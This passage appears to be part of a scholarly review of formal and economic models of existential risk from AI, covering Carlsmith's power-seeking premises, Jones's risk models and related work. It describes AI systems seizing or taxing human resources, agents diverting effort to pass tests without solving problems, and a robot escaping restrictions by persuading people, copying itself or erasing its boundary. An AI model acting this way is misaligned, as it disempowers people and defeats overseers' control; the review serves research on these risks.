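That verdict seems right, because a turning point of this kind depends on growth rates that someone has to choose. For example, if deception starts at 1 and doubles every year, while oversight starts at 8 and doubles every two years, deception overtakes oversight after six years. If oversight also doubles every year, deception never overtakes it. Without measurements of the two rates, the simulation can illustrate the worry but gives no reason to expect the collapse.

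### Growth weighed against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has written the best-known economic models of existential risk from AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI system that makes it richer but might kill everyone. While the system runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and the risk of extinction is δ per year. After T years, expected welfare is proportional to

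e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the probability that humanity has survived, and the second is the utility of the consumption that survivors enjoy. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the system for another year costs δ × v(c) in expected lives and gains g in consumption. Society should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/δ

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. Suppose that g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, so g/δ is 10. If utility is logarithmic, meaning each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, v rises from 6 to 10 when consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years. The chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so under the model, it is optimal to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

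If δ is 2 per cent instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should stop immediately. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to δ.

The result is also sensitive to risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. With a risk aversion of 2 and δ back at 1 per cent, society should run the system for only 4.5 years and accept a 4 per cent risk.

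In a second version, the whole risk comes at once when society adopts AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower rows, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption can't make a person's life much better. But someone who risks death for a longer life is risking years of life to gain more years, and that gain doesn't shrink as people get richer.

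Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, assumes that someone will build the AI and asks what safety is worth. If s is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones first uses deliberately cautious numbers, with an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.018, so society should spend at least about 1.8 per cent of GDP. His full baseline gives 15.8 per cent a year for ten years, even though it counts only people alive today. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

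Jones then ran the model ten million times with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

### The probability as an input

In all these calculations, Jones assumes a value for the risk of extinction. With his other baseline values unchanged, a risk of 1 per cent justifies spending 15.8 per cent of GDP, and a risk of 0.1 per cent justifies spending nothing. The model can't help anyone choose between estimates of the risk, so someone who thinks it is 10 per cent and someone who thinks it is one in a million can both use the model without having any reason to change their minds.

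Jones does not claim otherwise. He takes 1 per cent as a benchmark and mentions a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question. The informal arguments presumably influenced many of those researchers, so it would be circular to put their estimates into a model and then cite its output in support of the same arguments.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate. In one case, with growth of 30 per cent and a risk aversion of 1.5, the limit is only about 0.0028 per cent. Jones's limit is more than a thousand times higher, at 4.9 per cent, in a case with 10 per cent growth and a risk aversion of 2, although lower growth and higher risk aversion should both make AI less attractive. So even the level of acceptable risk, which these models are meant to determine,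 depends heavily on how the modeller values the future.

The models are still useful for decisions. They can show that a small risk would justify large spending, or that rich and cautious people have more to lose from a gamble on AI. But someone who doubts that AI is dangerous at all needs a model that could have shown no danger.

### Models in which the danger is a result

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, likewise complains that earlier economic work takes the harm for granted. The superintelligence in his model gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources that people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. It chooses how to get them, and it trades if people can punish theft at an acceptable cost.

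The more interesting case is one where people can neither punish it nor flee. The AI can take everything now, which is worth S, and then get only s in every later period because people produce less. Or it can tax them, which is worth T in every period. Thompson assumes that S > T > s. With a discount factor γ, the AI prefers to tax if

γ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, it taxes whenever γ is at least 2/3. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan, and so to rule like a rational autocrat. He also warns that developers who make AI short-sighted, hoping it will seek less power, could make it more likely to take everything at once.

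The result depends mainly on the assumption that T exceeds s, meaning that people who keep producing are worth more to the AI than whatever it could get after robbing them. The extinction argument implies that this is false, because a sufficiently capable system would have better uses for the land, energy and atoms that people depend on. If s were 50 in the example, the AI would take everything however patient it was. Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better at everything, its time is more valuable elsewhere, so it gains by leaving simple work to people. This is a good reason to trade with people who are there anyway, but it doesn't show that their work is worth the resources they use up.

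Thompson's model therefore refutes the claim that power and indifference to people are always enough for disaster. It can't refute the extinction argument, because it contradicts that argument's premise about resources and has no outcome in which people die out.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a simpler game, in which people choose whether to trust an AI system or strike first, and the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Peace is unstable if the system's incentive to confront people is zero or more. The theorem alone is not very informative, because a sceptic and a believer would disagree about the size of that incentive.

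#### Prices and shared losses

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models the probability of a disaster as depending on what AI agents do. Firms give their agents computing capacity, and the agents divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. An agent values both its firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task.

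When the agents neglect useful work, wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable, which draws them back to it. But this diversion also raises the probability q of an economy-wide loss. Such a loss would reduce profits but not change the agents' scores, so a higher q makes useful work less attractive to them.

In Pinter's numerical example, q = 1 − e^(−5X), where X is the share of capacity that agents divert, and the loss destroys 99 per cent of output. The same economy then has three equilibria:

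| Capacity diverted | Probability of the loss |
|---|---|
| About 3% | About 14% |
| About 35% | About 83% |
| About 87% | About 99% |

Agents divert little when they expect little diversion and a lot when they expect a lot. The equilibrium between these two is unstable because a small error in expectations grows. The probability of disaster is therefore a result of the model, unlike in Jones's papers, and it differs enormously between equilibria with identical inputs.

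Still, the link between diversion and disaster is an assumption. Pinter chose the formula for q, and the number 5 in it sets how dangerous diversion is. To get more realistic values, he prompted leading AI models for estimates, and the central estimates gave a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion. This exercise has the same weakness as a survey of researchers, because it also relies on opinions. The loss in the model also destroys output, not people, and some output always survives.

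#### Selection against helping people

In two other papers, competition between AI systems determines how they treat people. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) describes an economy of AI farmers who grow barley and hops, trade them to make beer, and choose how much beer to give to humans. They use the rest to expand. A farmer who gives away half its beer has half as much left for expansion as a selfish farmer with the same output. If 1 per cent of farmers are selfish and the others give away half, the selfish farmers acquire about 2 per cent of the new farms, and their share keeps growing.

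Chassang studied this with equations and with language models playing the farmers, each following a short written constitution that it could revise between rounds. Farmers that simply shared soon disappeared. Alignment lasted longer when the farmers refused to trade with those that didn't share, but it eventually collapsed. The best results came from farmers that shared and enforced sharing only while they were a large majority, because they avoided sacrificing themselves when outnumbered.

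People control nothing in this economy after they write the first constitutions. The model therefore assumes the loss of control that many informal arguments are meant to establish, and tests whether AI systems would keep providing for people afterwards.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to the extinction argument, because the human population in its model can fall to zero. Some AI copies help people and replicate less as a result, while others only replicate. All copies in a lineage share infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all at once. People then prefer to restore the copies that helped them, so helping acts as a kind of insurance against such failures.

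A small example shows how selection can favour it. Suppose that in a normal period selfish copies triple and helpful ones double. In one period out of ten, a failure leaves only a tenth of the selfish copies, while people restore all the helpful ones. If a fraction f of the lineage is helpful, its average logarithmic growth is

0.9 × ln(3 − f) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 + 0.9f)

This is highest at f = 0.2, so the lineage that comes to dominate in the long run is one-fifth helpful. If AI systems learn to repair themselves, so that half of the selfish copies survive a failure, the best f is zero. Lo and Zhao prove more general versions of both results: selection favours no helpfulness if people are too inaccurate in choosing which copies to restore, or if AI can restore itself well enough.

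Selection may also favour some helpfulness, but too little to prevent human decline. If people in the example needed three-tenths of the copies to be helpful, they would decline because selection favoured only one-fifth. They could then restore fewer systems, which would further weaken the incentive to help them. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, people can die out only if AI can keep growing without them, because as long as AI depends on them for repairs, their decline also reduces the number of AI systems and the harm those systems do.

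The model can thus either produce or avoid human extinction, as Kovarik and colleagues require. But Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI reduces human population growth, and that the effect increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. They don't derive this from what the systems do with land, energy or weapons. A sceptic can accept every theorem and still deny that an AI system copying itself would do people that much harm.

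## Splitting the argument into probabilities

The economic models take the probability of disaster as an input or derive it from behaviour the modeller assumed. A simpler way to get a probability is to split the argument into premises, judge how likely each is, and multiply the probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) did this with six premises about the years up to 2070. Some readers offered the report as an answer to Cowen's challenge.

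The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

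| Premise | Original probability | Product so far | Ten points higher | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% | 90% | 67.5% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% | 50% | 33.8% |
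| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% | 75% | 25.3% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 12.7% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% | 95% (unchanged) | 12.0% |

The original numbers give about 5 per cent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points more than doubles the result, and lowering each by ten points cuts it to 1.8 per cent. When Carlsmith put in his own low and high estimates, he got about 1 per cent and about 40 per cent. He calls his numbers "unstable" and says his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

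In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving his other four probabilities unchanged gives 9.9 per cent. That figure may still be too low if the systems arrive early, because his 40 per cent for the third premise allowed for 50 years of progress on the problem. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. Unlike his earlier estimates, this one had no deadline.

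### What the multiplication can test

The calculation can show that someone's opinions are inconsistent. For example, nobody can coherently assign a probability of 50 per cent to the whole argument and 40 per cent to one of its premises.

Splitting the argument can also show where people disagree. Carlsmith gave a shorter version with three premises: people can build APS systems by 2070 (65 per cent), aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive (35 per cent), and misaligned ones then cause an existential catastrophe (20 per cent). The product is 4.6 per cent. An AI safety researcher who reviewed the report gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. If Carlsmith adopted only the reviewer's first number, his result would rise to 6 per cent. With only the second it would rise to 12 per cent, and with only the third to 22 per cent. The two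 therefore have most to gain from discussing what happens after someone deploys a misaligned system.

The reviewer thought that few systems would be capable enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so people would probably get no warning. He also expected people to waste any warning they did get, as he thought they had wasted COVID-19, which did not lead to a ban on risky virus research. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. He expected an AI disaster that killed 50 million people to lead to research bans and intense international coordination.

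Splitting the argument also helps researchers sort the evidence. Hadshar organised her review around claims that she maps onto the six premises, so that a reader can see which premise a given experiment supports.

However, the calculation doesn't model how events would unfold. The report discusses how a system might gain power, for instance by hacking, earning money or coordinating with copies of itself, and what might stop it. The calculation includes none of this and uses only the number 0.4 for the fifth premise. If Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that capable agents would pursue power to a catastrophic extent, the fourth and fifth numbers should probably be lower, but multiplying them can't show whether he is right.

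Carlsmith's premises are more useful for organizing other models. A theorem about shutdown could inform the fourth premise, and a growth model could inform the fifth, because people have less time to correct failures if capabilities rise quickly. Someone would still have to turn each result into a probability, and the earlier sections give little reason to think this is easy.

### Long chains of premises

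Critics object that splitting an argument into premises pushes estimates down. People who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, and multiplying several moderate ones gives a low result whatever the subject. Three premises at 50 per cent each give 12.5 per cent, and six give 1.6 per cent. The reviewer noticed that the 5 per cent estimate lies between these two figures and worried that it reflected the method more than the evidence.

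The objection is known as the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI, notes that prediction markets in late March gave Trump a 75 per cent chance. This implied something like an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention if he did. Without a market to support them, such numbers would have sounded overconfident.

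Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes an explanation of the mistake. To estimate Trump's chance of winning a later stage, a forecaster has to imagine that he has already won the earlier ones, and so has turned out to be a stronger candidate than expected. Even people who know this find it hard to change their minds enough in response to a hypothetical event.

The effect can be large when one hidden factor influences several premises. Suppose that governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and that each of three premises is 10 per cent likely if they are competent and 90 per cent likely if they are not. Each premise then has an overall probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying these gives 12.5 per cent. But the chance that all three are true is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5 per cent. Multiplying gives this answer if each premise's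 probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Those probabilities are 50, 82 and 89 per cent, because each premise that turns out true is evidence of incompetence.

Carlsmith lists this danger himself. He replies that some events do require many things to happen, and that merging premises can hide how many. When the reviewer pressed him, he gave the example of predicting that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He also doubted that one factor drives all his premises, since the difficulty of aligning AI seems to have little to do with when people build it. But he was considering a stronger link between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment. If that raised the probability of his fifth premise from 40 to 80 per cent, his result would double to about 10 per cent.

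His shorter version is some evidence against the objection, because it has half as many premises and gives about the same answer. The evidence is weak, though, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and deliberately made the versions agree.

The reviewer proposed writing survival as a chain too, as a better check. If humanity survives only when three things go right, with probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the probability of survival is 22.5 per cent, although each number looks moderate. Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether survival needs all three. For example, researchers who were not very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. This is a fair reply, but a critic can also use it against the original chain if a catastrophe doesn't need all six premises.

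An existential catastrophe from AI doesn't require all six premises to be true, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay written for a contest on AI risk, tries to cover every route with a scenario model. It assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and estimates the risk of existential catastrophe at about 12 per cent, half of it from loss of control. So even a perfect estimate for the six premises could miss much of the existential risk from AI.

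Adding routes to disaster can instead make an estimate too high, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If ten independent routes each have a probability of 2 per cent, the chance that at least one happens is about 18 per cent. A forecaster who cautiously rounds each probability up to 5 per cent gets about 40 per cent.

### The Analytica model

In 2023 a group of modellers rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program in which the user draws variables as boxes and connects them with arrows. The model has about 150 elements. Its first page has a slider for each of the six probabilities, and in the simplest setting it multiplies them as Carlsmith did. The modellers hoped the model would help people with opposing views talk to each other. They cited a dispute over old oil platforms off the coast of California, in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations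 agree on a plan.

The modellers' main addition was a way to represent disagreement. Carlsmith's employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, had asked other researchers to review his report and estimate the probabilities of the same premises. The risks implied by their answers varied widely, with a median of 9.15 per cent. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept how he split the argument, so the model has no result for them. The modellers fitted a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise, then repeatedly drew six answers at random, one for each premise, to simulate an expert. The resulting risk was below 1 per cent for half of the simulated experts and above 15 per cent for a tenth.

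They also added "outside view" considerations, which compare the argument with others of its kind instead of examining its details. For example, past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, which is a reason for doubt, but the fate of animals that had to compete with humans is a reason for concern. The user decides how much weight to give each consideration, and how much to give the six premises by comparison. Participants at a later workshop suggested weighting the premises and the outside view equally. These weights are also judgements, and the model does not test them.

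The modellers show that making Carlsmith's numbers more uncertain only appears to lower the risk. It would be strange if knowing less about AI made it safer. When they started from his own numbers and made each one more uncertain, the median risk fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. Another analyst had made a similar change and also found a lower risk.

Suppose an argument has two premises, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 per cent. The average for each is 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent for both. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their median is 9 per cent, but their average is still 25 per cent, and the average is what matters for a decision. If we instead write the argument as a chain of conditions needed for survival, the same uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival.

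This is a modest success for formal modelling. A few lines of mathematics showed that, for this kind of argument, "the risk is small" does not follow from "we are very uncertain", although the inference sounded plausible in words.

The refutation assumes that the premises are independent. If both premises in the example always had the same probability, the products would be 1 and 81 per cent, averaging 41 per cent. The Analytica model treats the six premises as independent, so it can't represent the correlations critics of long chains worry about. Experts' answers are probably correlated, since someone pessimistic about aligning AI is often pessimistic about governments too.

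Participants at the workshop found the fourth premise especially hard to estimate. An estimate has to account for worlds where well-behaved AI systems help defend people, worlds where earlier accidents have already led to strict rules, and worlds where a dangerous system appears without warning. A system that gained power quietly, through manipulation or legal business, might never cause a trillion dollars of visible damage. A single probability for the premise is an average over all these cases, which few people can work out in their heads.

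### From threat descriptions to numbers

Engineers often use chains of probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors that split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates. This method works when engineers can list most of the ways a machine can fail, but nobody has such a list for general-purpose AI.

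In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider the missing list the central problem. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. To move events out of the last group, they propose that one team regularly write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The two teams repeat the process, and decision-makers receive a summary.

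Carpenter and colleagues take their precedent from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the wind and the amount of radioactive caesium. The insurers had to estimate only what the attack would cost. Carpenter and colleagues also want to estimate how often such events happen, which is much harder for an event that has never happened.

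Their mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, in which catastrophes occur at random times and each causes a random loss. The expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss. Suppose that AI accidents have so far cost $1 billion each and happened once a decade. Based on history alone, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A scenario that would cost $1 trillion and happen once in 1,000 years adds $1 billion a year, ten times as much. If the underwriters decide that once in 100,000 years is more realistic, it adds only $10 million a year. Ignoring the scenario could therefore be a serious mistake, but including it makes the total depend on a rate that nobody can check against past records.

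Carpenter and colleagues find that the process improves on estimates from observed history alone, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about its costs. They also find value in keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, studying several kinds of risk in parallel, and giving scenarios plenty of causal detail. They expect the detail to curb excessive pessimism, because underwriters can give an implausible story little weight. But the underwriters must also decide how many similar events each story stands for, since a bomb on one particular street corner is extremely unlikely, while a bomb in some American city is less so.

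The method also suits extinction less well than some other risks. Insurers measure harm in money, and extinction has no obvious price. The basic model allows catastrophes to recur, but extinction can happen only once.

Jackson and colleagues focus more on what happens once a scenario exists. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts and mainly covers misuse of AI, such as in cyberattacks, and some kinds of loss of control. They argue that researchers, who usually describe threats and estimate their probabilities separately, need to do both together. They also warn that a high score on a capability test does not measure risk, because harm depends on who uses the system, against whom, and how well the targets defend themselves.

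One of the two approaches uses past data to estimate the risk of a scenario without AI, then asks experts how much AI would change each step. For example, if criminals make 100 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs $2 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 150 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected loss rises to $24 million.

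The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. This can represent the correlations that simple multiplication misses, but the number of probabilities it requires grows quickly. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

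Most current models avoid estimating correlations by assuming independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Five quantities have 10 possible pairwise correlations, Carlsmith's six premises have 15, and ten quantities have 45. Estimating all of them might introduce more uncertainty than it removes, so many participants doubted that more detailed models are worth building while data are so poor. Added detail can also make a result that depends on guesses look precise.

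Participants thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, since they cover only some of the ways things can go wrong. Such methods can help compare safeguards but are less suitable for declaring a system safe. The paper recommends using several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, a government can still use the ranking.

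Few experts understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack well enough to estimate the probabilities, so some researchers ask language models to do it in the role of experts. Jackson and colleagues want more validation of this practice and warn that it is partly circular, because the estimates come from the kind of system whose risks are being assessed.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model, since there are no past AI catastrophes to check the whole model against. For example, researchers could measure how much AI help improves novices' performance on a hacking task, then compare the result with the improvement assumed in the model for that step. Loss of control is harder to study this way because it has no historical precedents and no agreed catalogue of steps like the one security researchers use for cyberattacks.

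## Why relevant models are hard to solve

The models described so far either leave out something that the argument for extinction relies on or are too complicated for anyone to solve. Solving a model here means proving what follows from its assumptions, which may be possible even if nobody knows whether the assumptions are true.

| Model | Premise it tests | Decisive assumption | What is missing | Can people solve it? |
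|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulation of the world | All of them | Someone could build it | Nothing | No |
| Turner and colleagues' theorems | An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown | All relabellings of a goal count equally | Training, and any harm to people | Yes |
| Theorems about power as a range of lotteries | Power helps with most goals | Goals are random and symmetric | Where goals come from, and when an agent gains by disempowering others | Yes, though no ranking by power covers every pair of positions |
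| The off-switch game | Restrictions on a capable agent fail | The agent's goal is to benefit people | How it came to have that goal | Yes |
| Growth model of AI research | Each improvement makes the next come sooner | The value of r, the returns to research | Oversight, and any harm to people | Yes, but estimates of r vary widely |
| Jones's economic models | None, because the risk is an input | The probability of extinction | A cause of extinction | Yes |
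| Carlsmith's six premises | All six, but only by judgement | The probability of each premise | How events would unfold | Yes, by multiplication |

This difficulty could be accidental, in which case better modellers will overcome it, or it could be unavoidable. Biologists have argued about a similar question since the 1960s.

### Generality, realism and precision

A biologist could try to predict how several species will evolve and compete in a changing environment by modeling everything that matters. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that this would take perhaps 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. A good computer of the time could not have solved the equations, and any solution would have been an algebraic expression too complicated for a reader to understand.

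Biologists therefore simplify. Levins argued that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision together, and he described three strategies:

- Many fishery biologists give up generality. They measure what matters to one species over a short period and make exact predictions about it.
- Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism. Their equations for predators and prey leave out time lags and crowding, much as a physicist leaves out friction.
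- Levins himself gave up precision. His models assume only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so they predict which of two populations will be more varied but not by how much.

The theorems about power resemble the physicists' work, while the *AI 2027* forecast is closer to the fishery biologists'. People who argue informally about AI give up even more precision than Levins did. A critic who asks for a mathematical model is asking for that precision to be restored, and if Levins is right, the modeller will have to give up some generality or realism to do so.

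The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober attacked the trade-off in 1993. Plutynski (2006) quotes their definitions. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. It is precise if it predicts exact values. Now compare two equations for the growth of a population of size N:

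dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + aN²

A negative a represents crowding. The second equation includes the first as the case a = 0, so it covers more populations. It also accounts for one more factor and gives exact predictions once someone has measured r and a. By these definitions, adding a term improved the model without any sacrifice.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that he had never denied this. A poor model can improve in every respect at once, but a good one eventually reaches a point where improving it further in one respect makes it worse in another. He also denied that zero is just another value of a. A biologist who adds crowding to a model has to look for it and measure it, and adding predators that eat nothing clutters a model without making it more general.

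Adding detail can even make a model less realistic. Levins's example is a model in which plants need "nutrients", which is vague but true. If the modeller replaces that word with zinc and magnesium, the model implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. Similarly, a model of AI in which "restrictions" may fail is vague, but one whose only restriction is a lock implies that nobody could talk a guard into opening the door.

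Levins described a practical limit but did not prove that it holds everywhere. In *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, Rice (2025) similarly considers a related trade-off highly dependent on context, not a strict theoretical limit. The question for AI is therefore how far modelers are from the point where they have to make such a trade-off.

### The minimum-complexity conjecture

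Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all their conditions for being informative may be too complex to analyse, because each condition seems to add complexity. The alternative, experimenting with ever more powerful AI, may be too dangerous. They conclude that the risk of extinction from AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

Kovarik came to this idea while studying proposals for making AI safe. He wanted the simplest model in which he could prove what a proposed algorithm would do. In the simple models he tried, the algorithm worked, but so did reinforcement learning from human feedback, an existing method that is easier to use. The models evidently lacked the problem that the new algorithm was supposed to solve. When he imagined models rich enough to contain the problem, he could no longer analyse them, and could again only argue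 informally that a goal would have loopholes. He did find solvable models in which only the new algorithm worked, but he had to give up any hope that they represented reality.

He conjectures that every problem has a minimum complexity, below which a model can't show anything interesting about it, and that the minimum for AI risk may be higher than people can handle, though he says he is not fully convinced. One researcher's unsuccessful search is weak evidence, particularly since he was looking for models of safety methods and not of the extinction argument itself.

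An example from Kovarik and colleagues gives a better reason to take the conjecture seriously. Suppose people draw a chalk circle around a powerful robot and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone to carry out its plans, build a second robot that has received no such order, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of. A model with only a robot, a circle and an unbreakable rule is easy to solve but allows none of these actions. To allow them, the modeller must add people who respond to persuasion, parts that can become another robot, chalk that comes off, and some physics that the robot's designer doesn't know.

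These additions multiply the number of possible states. A robot on a five-by-five board has 25 possible positions. If each square can be intact, dismantled or occupied by a copy of the robot, the board has 3²⁵ possible states, or about 847 billion. A ten-by-ten board has about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

### From more complexity to no solution

A solvable model may still exist, because regularities in a problem can make a large model manageable. Kovarik and colleagues themselves count some variants of poker as solvable, and one of those has far more states than the small board with copies.

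Nor does a rich subject always need a rich model. Levins pointed out that population geneticists summarise all the physiological interactions of an organism's genes in one quantity, its fitness. Someone might find a similar summary for the many ways in which an AI system could escape its restrictions. The price of a summary is lost information: a low fitness doesn't tell a biologist what is wrong with the animal. (The reverse also happens. The rules of the Game of Life take a few lines, yet no general procedure can determine whether a given pattern will eventually die out.)

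Kovarik and colleagues also require experts to find near-optimal strategies, which is a higher standard than the extinction argument needs. To show that extreme optimisation ends in extinction, it would be enough to prove that all such strategies end that way, without finding any of them. In the board game Hex, where two players take turns placing pieces, mathematicians have proved that the first player has a winning strategy on a board of any size, although nobody knows what it is on large boards. The second player can't have one, because the first player could then make an arbitrary move and use that strategy themselves, and an extra piece is never a disadvantage in Hex. Turner and colleagues likewise proved facts about optimal policies without working the policies out.

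The model must not contain "human" as a basic building block, because the argument relies on the difficulty of defining such words. This makes it hard to prove that everyone dies, since the proof seems to require a definition of "everyone", and a designer could use the same definition to forbid killing them. A theorist could avoid this problem by proving that the agent takes apart every structure in the environment, which leaves no humans under any definition. Another option, suggested by Kovarik, is to let the person who designs the environment know things that the agent's designer does not.

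The paper's examples can't settle the conjecture either, because Kovarik and colleagues were not searching for a solvable model. They chose most of the examples to show that no condition is redundant, and deliberately made them contrived. The conjecture is plausible but unproven. Researchers can still learn something without a complete model, so they need not wait for an answer.

### Dividing the argument

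One approach is to model a single step of the argument. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines the step from an incomplete goal to a bad outcome. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the robot's goal includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the attributes can't all increase forever.

For example, suppose that in a version with two attributes, people value a state of the world at ln x + ln y, where x is factory output and y is clean water. Each doubling of either one adds the same amount of value. The sum x + y cannot exceed 10, and the robot's goal is to increase x.

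| x | y | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

At the start, some resources are unused, so the robot can increase x without reducing y, and people benefit. Once it reaches (8, 2), it can increase output only by reducing the amount of water. By (9.58, 0.42) people are no better off than at the start, and after that they are worse off. Anyone who checked the robot's work only up to (8, 2) would conclude that its goal was good.

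Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete goal eventually makes things arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold. The first is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If people valued x + y, this condition would fail, because the robot could move from (8, 2) to (10, 0) and the value would stay at 10. The second is that some attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough. If the water could never drop below 1, the robot would have to stop at (9, 1), where people are still better off than at the start. The theorem covers every way of optimising that eventually pushes the goal as far as it will go, so one can apply it without knowing the robot's strategy.

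A recommendation system illustrates the result. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but can put only two of these in the goal. Whichever two they choose, the system first creates value and later destroys it.

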